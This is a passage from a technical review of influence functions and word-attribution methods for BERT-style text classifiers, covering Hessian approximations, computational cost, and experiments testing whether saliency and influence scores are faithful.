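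A fitted mean meets all three conditions. A BERT classifier fails the last two, since its loss is not convex and people usually stop training before it has converged. Networks with ReLU units also fail the first, because ReLU has a corner. Koh and Liang dealt with a different loss that has a corner by using a smoothed version of it to calculate influence.

When the loss isn't convex, the usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI for some small positive λ. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for a small image network, a curvature of 1 hardly changes. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.0001, the formula multiplies the gradient by about 99 instead of 10,000. A curvature of −0.005, which would otherwise reverse the sign of that direction's contribution, becomes 0.005.

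Stopping early harms the ranking less. According to Han and colleagues, the estimate may then still equal the true influence plus a constant that is the same for every training example, which would change the scores but not their order.

These repairs make the score computable, but they also change what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2022 analysis by Bae and colleagues, which concluded that influence functions on neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining without the example. Roughly, this function describes how the trained model would shift if the example had a different weight and a penalty kept the model's parameters and outputs close to their present values. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but it would be a mistake to read the score as a forecast of retraining.

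### Doing without the full Hessian

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill about 40 petabytes of storage, so nobody computes it. Koh and Liang calculate s = H⁻¹g_test once for each test example, after which every training example needs only the dot product s · g. They find s without forming H by using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

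LiSSA, a method by Agarwal and colleagues that Koh and Liang adopted, finds s by repeated correction. It starts from s₀ = g_test and then computes

sⱼ = g_test + (I − H̃) sⱼ₋₁

where H̃ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. In one dimension, with a curvature of 0.5 and a test gradient of 1, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. The curvature must not exceed 1, or the user has to scale the loss down first. LiSSA keeps the whole formula and adds only sampling noise, but the user has to run it again for every test text.

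K-FAC approximates the Hessian itself, one layer at a time. A square layer in the base version of BERT has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, so it has 589,824 weights, and its block of the Hessian has about 350 billion entries. K-FAC replaces the block with a combination of two 768 × 768 matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The two matrices hold about 1.2 million numbers in all, and inverting each of them is enough to invert their combination.

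K-FAC is approximate because it ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs and its output gradients as statistically independent. EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error by measuring the curvature again along the directions that K-FAC finds, which takes another pass through the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues left out this correction because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve the results.

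Another approach is to shrink the gradients. A single gradient for a model of BERT's size takes up about 400 megabytes, so storing one for each IMDB training review would take 10 terabytes. Multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix can reduce it to, say, 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients, and the whole set then takes up 0.4 gigabytes. TRAK, a 2023 method, uses these projected gradients and treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, which leaves a matrix small enough to invert directly. It then averages the scores over several trained models or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

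TrackStar also projects the gradients. It replaces the Hessian with the gradients' autocorrelation matrix, which measures how their entries vary together over both the training and test examples. It then scales every gradient to the same length, so its scores are cosine similarities instead of estimated changes in loss.

The simplest method replaces H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which leaves the gradient similarity g_test · g. One training step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg, which lowers the test loss by about η g_test · g. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these products over several checkpoints. It doesn't require a convex loss or a finished training run.

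Gradient similarity does not correct for what the rest of the data supports. In the two-weight classifier above, a shared "8/10" would count no more than a shared "good". Koh and Liang found a worse problem in a linear classifier that distinguished images of the digit 7 from images of the digit 1. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, though many of the truly harmful images had the test image's label. This happened because pixel values are never negative. Word counts are never negative either, so a linear text classifier that uses them would have the same problem. BERT's internal values can be positive or negative, so it does not necessarily have this problem.

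Relative influence, a proposal by Barshan and colleagues from 2020, deals with a different weakness. A badly fitted outlier has such a large gradient that it can rank near the top for many unrelated test examples. Dai and colleagues use a version that divides the score by the size of the training gradient, measured with the same approximate Hessian:

g_test · H⁻¹g / √(g · H⁻¹g)

This favours training examples whose gradients point in the relevant direction over those with merely large ones, but the result no longer estimates a leave-one-out effect. In the example with five numbers, there is only one parameter, so the division leaves only the sign of each training example's gradient. The number 10 would score 4 and the number 1 would score −4, although removing 10 changes the test loss more than twice as much as removing 1.

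### Following the training run

Unrolling methods drop the assumption that training ended at a minimum and trace an example's effect through the steps that training really took. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, set out the basic formula. If training runs for T steps and leaves example z out of step t, the final test loss changes by about

ηₜ g_test · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) g

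Now g is the gradient at step t, when the model saw the example. Each factor in brackets carries the resulting displacement through one later step, using that step's learning rate and Hessian. The formula doesn't require inverting a Hessian, so the loss need not be convex.

The formula is closely related to Koh and Liang's. If the parameters are at a minimum and the learning rate η is constant, adding up the effects of many steps gives the series η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …], which equals H⁻¹ when the loss is convex and η is small enough. The total effect is then Koh and Liang's g_test · H⁻¹g, apart from the constant 1/n.

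Deng and colleagues point out that this version describes plain gradient descent, while most modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Their corrected version also tracks an example's effect through those averages.

SOURCE, a form of unrolling that requires less computation, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the approximate Hessian as constant within each. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to every training example's weight, by working backwards through the whole run and reloading each earlier state of the model.

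MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but the derivative still gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing an example. The derivative of the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with respect to the weight on 10 is 1.2, so MAGIC too would predict that removing 10 shifts the mean by −1.2, whereas the actual shift is −1.5.

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because they start from different random parameters and read the examples in a different order. Most methods therefore estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average. In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix every source of randomness and predict how this particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different, which is closer to what someone with a puzzling prediction wants to know. Their method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights on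 the training examples changes the derivative only a little, and many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and trace only the data used after that.

### The cost, in 2020 and now

Han and colleagues used LiSSA to apply influence functions to BERT. To keep the calculation manageable, they froze the first 8 of the model's 12 layers and trained on only 10,000 examples. Scoring those examples for one test input still took about 10 minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, the 50 sentences they sampled from SST-2's development set would take over 8 hours, and the full set of 872 would take about six days. This is one reason studies from those years examine so few predictions.

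The calculation is now much faster, partly because hardware has improved. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, combine EK-FAC with projection on four H200 cards with 141 gigabytes of memory each. They process 337 training sequences per second for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which is several times the size of BERT, and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter model. They timed only 512 sequences, but if these rates held, 10,000 examples would take about 30 seconds for the small model and 30 minutes for the large one.

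Other set-ups are slower. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reports that EK-FAC took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ran EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, and plain gradient similarity on models of up to 72 billion.

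Which method takes the least compute depends on how many predictions a user wants to explain. For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. With a small image classifier and one test image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one A100, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant because they reuse their work on the training examples for every test example.

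In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation MAGIC needs for large sets of predictions. One backward pass through training can measure each training example's influence on any weighted sum of test losses. They choose a limited number of these sums and estimate each prediction's scores from the results. This takes one extra forward pass for each backward pass.

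Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full unrolling that time and hardware allow, because MAGIC was by far the most accurate of the four methods they compared on GPT-2. Unrolling requires control of the training run or saved checkpoints from it. Anyone who trains a BERT-size classifier controls the run, and the model is small enough to make MAGIC practical for a handful of predictions.

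### A ranking of whole examples

All of these methods give each training example a score, which ranks the training set for one prediction. Han and colleagues give a typical result for a classifier trained on MNLI. The classifier correctly chose entailment for a test pair from HANS with the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". In the first supporting example they list, the hypothesis repeats the premise, "Because you're having fun", word for word. The first opposing example also has two very similar sentences, in which John remarks that something might be so, but its label is non-entailment.

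A reader who knows about lexical overlap will recognize it in these pairs. But the supporting pair, like the test pair, also has a short hypothesis with no negation, and the absence of negation is another clue in MNLI. The influence score is a sum over the model's parameters and doesn't separate these features. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training example can score highly because it shares a different feature with the test example, one that tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. Kowal and colleagues likewise object that scores for whole examples give little insight into the features behind a model's behaviour. Koh and Liang derived a version that scores the features of a training example, and Bergson can score single tokens, but the standard output is a list of texts, and a person has to read them and guess what they have in common.

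## Do word scores point to what the classifier used?

Word scores are easier to read than a ranking of whole training examples, but different methods can give very different scores for the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues found that the L2 norm and gradient times input put the token "eastwood" at opposite ends of the ranking. Integrated gradients gives it a middling score. A fourth method, LIME, hides random subsets of the words, records how the output changes and fits a linear model to the results. LIME ranks "eastwood" lowest in Bastings and colleagues' paper, but in the middle in their December 2022 summary of the work.

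We can't check directly which method is right, because we don't know how much "eastwood" mattered to the classifier. Asking people which words should matter tests whether the scores are plausible, but not whether they are faithful to what the classifier used. A classifier may reach the right label through a quirk of grammar that no annotator would think to mark.

Because researchers don't know which words a classifier used, they have mainly checked word scores in two ways. They remove the highest-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes, or they plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know which words the classifier has to use.

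### Deleting the highest-scoring words

A 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues popularised two deletion measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the highest-scoring words. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, so a low value is better. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.40 without the top five words, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If it is 0.90 with only those five words, sufficiency is 0.05.

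Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used a simpler measure, the percentage of tokens they had to replace before the predicted label changed. They started with the highest-scoring tokens and replaced each with the model's unknown-word token. The table gives the average percentage for BERT, where lower is better. KernelSHAP, the only method here that doesn't use gradients, estimates each token's average contribution over many partly hidden versions of the text.

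| Method | Financial headlines | SST-2 | IMDB | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 50 | 46 | 28 |
| SmoothGrad | 68 | 46 | 45 | 27 |
| Integrated gradients | 68 | 38 | 39 | 24 |
| KernelSHAP | 60 | 22 | 10 | 15 |
| Random scores | 72 | 61 | 58 | 51 |

Every method beat random scores, though the gradient methods barely did so on the headlines. KernelSHAP did best throughout, but the test favours it because KernelSHAP computes its scores by hiding words, which is also how the test evaluates them.

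Deletion also fails when a text contains redundant evidence. If either of two words is enough for the label, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so the test scores that word as unimportant. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* For example, deleting the rating from Pezeshkpour and colleagues' IMDB test reviews flipped far fewer predictions than reversing it did. In many of those reviews, a deletion test would penalise a method for highlighting a rating that could change the prediction.

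### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues built datasets in which they knew the answer. They added nonsense tokens to the model's vocabulary, sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels by a rule. These synthetic texts made each dataset 20% larger. There were three rules:

- Single token: one token always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also in the text.
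- Ordered pair: if both tokens are present, the one that comes first determines the label. Under this rule, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has label 0.

For the context and order rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a single token did not reliably indicate the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on more than one token. In a film review, for example, "3" means little unless "out of 10" follows it.

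They applied each rule to SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, of which annotators had marked 9% as toxic. They then trained BERT and an LSTM (an older recurrent network with about 5 million parameters) on each modified dataset.

Before scoring any words, they checked that each classifier used its shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, with labels set by the rule, every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three rules.

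Two measures then compare the scores with the known shortcut. Precision at k is the share of the shortcut's k tokens that are among the k highest-scoring tokens, so finding only one token of a pair gives 0.5. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all of the shortcut's tokens. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

These are the results for BERT, with precision first and mean rank in brackets:

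| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.99 (1) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
| Gradient of logit, mean | 0.41 (12) | 0.44 (21) | 0.42 (21) | 0.41 (132) | 0.38 (203) | 0.41 (206) | 0.41 (48) | 0.45 (70) | 0.44 (72) |
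| Gradient times input | 0.29 (17) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.59 (106) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 (16) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.59 (105) | 0.35 (213) | 0.50 (190) | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| Integrated gradients of logit, padding baseline | 0.79 (4) | 0.27 (18) | 0.14 (14) | 0.28 (120) | 0.47 (243) | 0.27 (141) | 0.36 (3) | 0.46 (92) | 0.18 (31) |
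| Integrated gradients of logit, mask baseline | 0.71 (2) | 0.58 (14) | 0.71 (5) | 0.99 (1) | 0.64 (109) | 0.61 (83) | 0.70 (4) | 0.50 (65) | 0.47 (41) |
| Integrated gradients of probability, mask baseline | 0.48 (5) | 0.48 (13) | 0.56 (9) | 0.80 (10) | 0.47 (106) | 0.48 (95) | 0.28 (31) | 0.29 (66) | 0.29 (50) |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 (1) | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) | 0.99 (2) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) | 1.00 (1) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |
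| LIME, mask token | 0.98 (1) | 0.62 (13) | 0.78 (5) | 0.93 (13) | 0.76 (105) | 0.67 (52) | 0.99 (1) | 0.58 (80) | 0.70 (12) |

The rows with a mask baseline use 1,000 steps, and the LIME rows use 3,000 partly hidden copies of each text.

With the L1 or L2 norm, the plain gradient needed only a single backward pass to find the planted tokens almost every time, even in IMDB reviews of about 200 tokens. This is the best evidence for gradient saliency on text. It also shows that an unsigned score can be useful, though such scores are commonly assumed to be too crude.

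Taking the mean of the same slopes cut precision to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time.

Integrated gradients worked best with the mask baseline and the logit. Using the probability instead of the logit lowered precision for the single token in the toxicity data from 0.70 to 0.28. Computing the integral more accurately, with 1,000 steps instead of 100, made almost no difference to the rankings, except for the context rule when the output was a probability. With a zero baseline, the results matched those of gradient times input almost exactly.

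The mean ranks suggest that gradient times input usually put the planted token either at the top or near the bottom. For the single token in SST-2, it ranked the token first 29% of the time. Since the mean rank was 17, the token's average rank the rest of the time must have been about 23, and SST-2 sentences average only about 20 tokens. The low ranks probably came from large negative scores. A developer who sorted by absolute value might have noticed the token, but would have read it as evidence against the label, even though the token had determined that label.

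### The same methods on an LSTM

The ranking of the methods was quite different for the LSTM:

| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 (1) | 0.50 (11) | 0.51 (15) | 1.00 (1) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) | 0.37 (2) | 0.54 (26) | 0.56 (13) |
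| Gradient, mean | 0.28 (7) | 0.23 (21) | 0.28 (20) | 0.25 (152) | 0.27 (123) | 0.20 (153) | 0.59 (6) | 0.48 (31) | 0.60 (21) |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 (1) | 0.76 (8) | 0.92 (3) | 1.00 (1) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) | 1.00 (1) | 0.68 (16) | 0.88 (5) |
| Integrated gradients of logit, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.72 (11) | 0.83 (6) | 1.00 (1) | 0.67 (118) | 0.79 (95) | 1.00 (1) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
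| LIME, unknown-word token | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) | 1.00 (1) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |
| Random scores | 0.06 (11) | 0.10 (16) | 0.10 (17) | 0.00 (120) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) | 0.03 (27) | 0.07 (36) | 0.06 (36) |

Gradient times input was perfect on every single-token shortcut, but its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35 when the token worked as a shortcut only in a certain context. The L2 norm did well on BERT but typically found only one of the two tokens in a pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input directly past the layer, make its gradients less noisy. A good result on one model or one simple shortcut does not guarantee a good result on another.

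All these figures come from one training run per classifier. The planted rules are also cleaner than real shortcuts. A nonsense token always determines the label and nothing else in the text predicts it as well, whereas the high scores given in IMDB reviews have a few exceptions and the classifier can also use the rest of the review. The test also doesn't cover shortcuts such as lexical overlap, which isn't tied to a particular token that could be highlighted.

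### Leaving nothing else to learn

Zhou and colleagues modified their data more drastically. They kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then added an artificial feature that matched the new label. Without that feature, a classifier's expected accuracy is at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the original content is useless for predicting the new label, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using the added feature. Nearly all of the total score should then fall on the part of the input they changed.

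The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were tested only on images, along with LIME, SHAP and an image method called GradCAM. The task was to distinguish similar species of birds, and the features added to the images included watermarks, blurring and shifts in colour. None of the five methods consistently put nearly all of its score on the changed region. SHAP did best, with 69% of its score on regions that made up 40% of the image on average. The share of the score on the changed region did not reliably rise as the classifiers became more accurate during training, although they must have relied increasingly on the added feature.

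Their text experiments tested attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different words. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Yet in the first model they trained, articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

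In a harder version, the articles in only one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys. When the matching articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average and the decoys 12.6%. When they were in the first half, they averaged 15.9%, but the standard deviation over 11 training runs was 25.7 percentage points, so a single model's attention could be badly misleading.

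These results are compatible with the L2 norm's good performance on BERT. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total score that each method gave to the planted tokens, whereas Bastings and colleagues measured how highly each method ranked them. An unsigned method gives every token a positive score, so it can rank the planted token first and still spread most of the total over the other tokens in a long review.

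The image experiments also showed a weakness that affects text. When only positive images had a watermark, the methods detected its presence more easily than its absence, though a classifier can use either. In natural language inference, the absence of a negation is a clue for entailment, but a method that scores the words in a text cannot score a missing word.

### Random weights and manipulated gradients

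If word scores reflect what a classifier has learned, they should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), comparing saliency maps from trained and randomised image classifiers, largely by eye. Zafar and colleagues adapted it to text and measured the difference numerically, using four BERT-like models on each of four datasets. They compared the top 25% of tokens in two rankings by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. In a 20-token sentence, the top 25% is five tokens. Two rankings that share four of those five score 0.67, while two random rankings average about 0.15.

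One comparison was between two classifiers trained the same way from different random starting values. The other was between a trained classifier and a copy with its final layers reset to random values.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

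With the plain gradient, a trained classifier's top tokens were as similar to a randomised copy's as to another trained classifier's. Every method beat random scores in the deletion test, even on the randomised copies. A good deletion result is therefore weak evidence unless the same method does clearly worse on a randomised model.

But this is weaker evidence against the word scores than it seems. The randomised copies kept the language-model layers, which sit below the classification layers and do most of the processing, so it is not surprising that the copies were sensitive to similar words. The gradient scores were also unsigned, so they would not show that a word had switched from favouring one label to favouring the other.

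The disagreement between the two trained classifiers' word scores is also ambiguous. Implementation invariance requires equal scores only if two networks agree on every possible input, and these two agreed only on most test texts. They may have relied on different words, which is plausible in reviews that praise a film several times. In that case, both sets of scores could be faithful, but neither would be a safe guide to the training data.

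Someone can also deliberately make a model's gradients misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Junlin Wang and colleagues merged a classifier with a second network that hardly affected its predictions but dominated its gradients, which shifted the high scores to irrelevant words. This is possible because a small change to a function's value can greatly change its slope. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. The attack requires control of the model's weights, so it matters mainly to auditors examining a model that someone else supplied.

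### Texts with words missing

Deletion tests run a classifier on texts full of gaps or mask tokens, and its training data may not have included such texts. The usual objection is that we can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text was unlike the training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), consider this objection too weak. For a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. The real problem, in their view, is that the output for a strange text depends on things the classifier did not learn from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask. The training data contained no masks, so the output for a mask depends largely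 on the model's random starting values and training settings. The importance score depends on them too, though most people would take it to show what the model had learned.

Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and found that accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with mask tokens or stopped the model from attending to them. Replacing the words with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did, which is another reason to distrust a zero baseline.

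To remedy this, they train the classifier on incomplete texts. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered ordinary test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

On SNLI, training on incomplete texts also reduced LIME's lead over integrated gradients in sufficiency, from 24 points with ordinary training to 6. Much of LIME's apparent advantage therefore came from how the classifier handled unfamiliar inputs.

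The same experiments show that a method can easily do well on a deletion test without a theory of what the model computes. Random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best result, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI with ordinary training, the classifier was slightly more confident when given only the words random search kept than when given the full text. Feng and colleagues had already described in 2018 how neural models often remain confident after most of the input is removed.

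Another remedy, which Hooker and colleagues proposed for images in 2019, is to remove the top-scoring features from the training data as well and then retrain, so that the classifier learns from inputs with gaps. But Zhou and colleagues object that the retrained model may reach the same accuracy using a different feature, which would lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the original model had not needed the removed one. Retraining also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of one prediction.

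In 2026, Guide Labs, a company that aims to build interpretable models, used masking from the start of language-model training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful score. The score must predict the effect of a stated change to the input within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for inputs with that change. A plain gradient on an ordinary classifier isn't guaranteed to meet the first condition. Training on incomplete texts helps meet the second, but it produces a new classifier, so it can't explain a prediction that an existing classifier has already made.

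### Why faithfulness measures disagree

Different measures of faithfulness often favour different methods. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures correlate only weakly and that a method which ranks first on one is often last on another. They conclude that researchers should report several measures and how they disagree.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement among faithfulness measures. They show that eight measures differ in which altered inputs are compared with the original, which response counts as favourable and how the results are combined. Some test whether the scores predict changes in the output, some whether removing the top-scoring words changes it, and others whether keeping only those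 words preserves it.

A short review shows how two of these can conflict. Suppose a classifier gives "Superb acting and never dull" a 0.96 probability of being positive, and compare two explanations that each highlight one word:

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
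| "never" | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

"Never" scores higher on comprehensiveness because without it the review describes the film as dull, while "superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it is enough for the label alone. Both highlights are accurate if their meaning is stated, but readers can't tell that meaning from a coloured word. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the purpose of an explanation has to determine which claim to test.

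Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, are more optimistic. They put ten measures of faithfulness into a common form and prove that, under certain conditions, one set of scores would be best on all ten. They then train a network to approximate those scores and report the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks involving images, text and tables.

However, the proof requires scores between 0 and 1 whose sums rank every set of words by the effect of removing it. No such scores exist for the review above. Removing "never" alone lowers the probability by 0.41, but removing "never" and every other word except "superb" lowers it by only 0.01. The larger set would therefore need the smaller sum, which is impossible because adding non-negative scores cannot lower a sum. DeepFaith may still be a good compromise among the measures, but they still conflict.

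Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise holds that no single measure is enough for every task. For finding shortcuts, the planted test has the advantage that its creators decide in advance which tokens determine the label, so a good method should rank those tokens first.

### Which methods score well now

Recent comparisons mostly use newer methods and larger models, and tend to favour layer-wise relevance propagation and methods based on a network's internal activations. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 language model failures and, for each, altered the highest-scoring tokens until the failure disappeared. Two forms of relevance propagation succeeded in all 60 cases, after about two tokens were altered, while the plain gradient did not succeed in some.

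*Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests classifiers closer to those in the older studies, built from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2. Its method contrasts a text's activations with those of reference texts. This method did better than the others tested, but on the models other than BERT it was compared only with five methods based on attention or activations, so those results do not show whether it would beat the L2 norm of the gradient. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does compare its method with gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Its method scored highest on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including on IMDB reviews.

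All three papers judge the scores by masking or altering tokens, and two of them report that their own method outperformed the others. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting tokens can produce unfamiliar inputs, so many implementations substitute a baseline token instead, but this only reduces the problem. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) comes closer to planting by training models on data in which neither particular words nor their positions carry any signal about the label. Any consistent preference for certain words or positions must therefore come from the scoring method.

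These results make relevance propagation a reasonable choice for a large language model, but they don't justify replacing the L2 norm on a BERT classifier, where it has passed the more demanding test of finding tokens known to matter.

### When to trust the score of a word

Word scores are most trustworthy when the classifier is a BERT-size model, the suspected shortcut consists of one or two words, and the score is the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient. A high score is then worth taking seriously, though it does not indicate which label the word favours. For any other model or method, it is safest to test the method first, as Zhou and colleagues advise, on a model that is certain to use a known feature. With a BERT-size classifier, this takes one extra training run. The planted feature should resemble the suspected one, because gradient times input would have passed a single-token test on the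 LSTM perfectly, even though it failed on pairs.

For one prediction, it is also easy to check a high score directly by changing the word and running the classifier again. Ross and colleagues used this method to show that a rating had been decisive, without needing a saliency score. The replacement should keep the text natural and, where possible, support the other label, because deleting a word may have no effect if other words support the same prediction.

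A low score is harder to check than a high one. The gradient may be small because the output is saturated, and changing the word alone may leave the output unchanged because another word supports the same prediction. Showing that the classifier didn't use the word would require changing it together with each combination of words that might have the same effect.

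## Do influence scores point to the training examples that mattered?

Koh and Liang designed influence scores to estimate what happens when a training example is missing, so removing examples and retraining is a natural way to test them. Han and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier trained on 10,000 examples. For each test text, they removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores, the 1,000 with the lowest, the 1,000 closest to zero, or 1,000 at random. They retrained the classifier after each removal and measured how its confidence in the original prediction changed. The test texts were 50 sentences from SST-2 and 30 pairs from HANS, and they repeated the experiment with five random starting points.

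| Examples removed | Sentiment (change in points) | Inference (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (supporting) | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Lowest scores (opposing) | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores near zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

Removing the supporting examples lowered confidence far more than removing random ones did. Removing the opposing examples had a weaker effect, leaving confidence just under 2 points higher than random removal did in both tasks. In the inference task, that is not much more than the margin of error.

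This experiment is the most direct evidence that influence scores work on a text classifier, but it removes a tenth of the training set at a time. Someone investigating a prediction usually reads the first five or ten examples, and those could be badly chosen even if the top 1,000 matter as a group. The experiment also doesn't control for the mix of labels. If most of the supporting examples have the predicted label, removing them makes that label rarer in the training data, which would lower confidence in it whatever the texts contained. Removing 1,000 random examples with the same mix of labels would have shown how much of the drop came from the change in label frequency.

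### Saliency and influence on the same predictions

Han and colleagues also checked whether influence scores agree with word scores, computed as gradient times input. In one experiment, they took the highest-scoring word in each test text and found the training examples that contained it and had the predicted label. In sentiment classification, these examples tended to have higher influence scores than examples containing a medium-scoring or low-scoring word. In natural language inference, the trend was the opposite.

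In the other experiment, they deleted one word from the test text, computed the influence scores again and counted how many of the top training examples stayed the same:

| Word deleted | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | Inference, top 10 | Inference, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest word score | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median word score | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
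| Lowest word score | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

They expected the largest change after deleting the word that most supported the prediction. That happened for sentiment, but for inference the largest change came from deleting the word that most opposed it. They concluded that the two methods are consistent for sentiment but not for inference, where they think influence functions may be more suitable.

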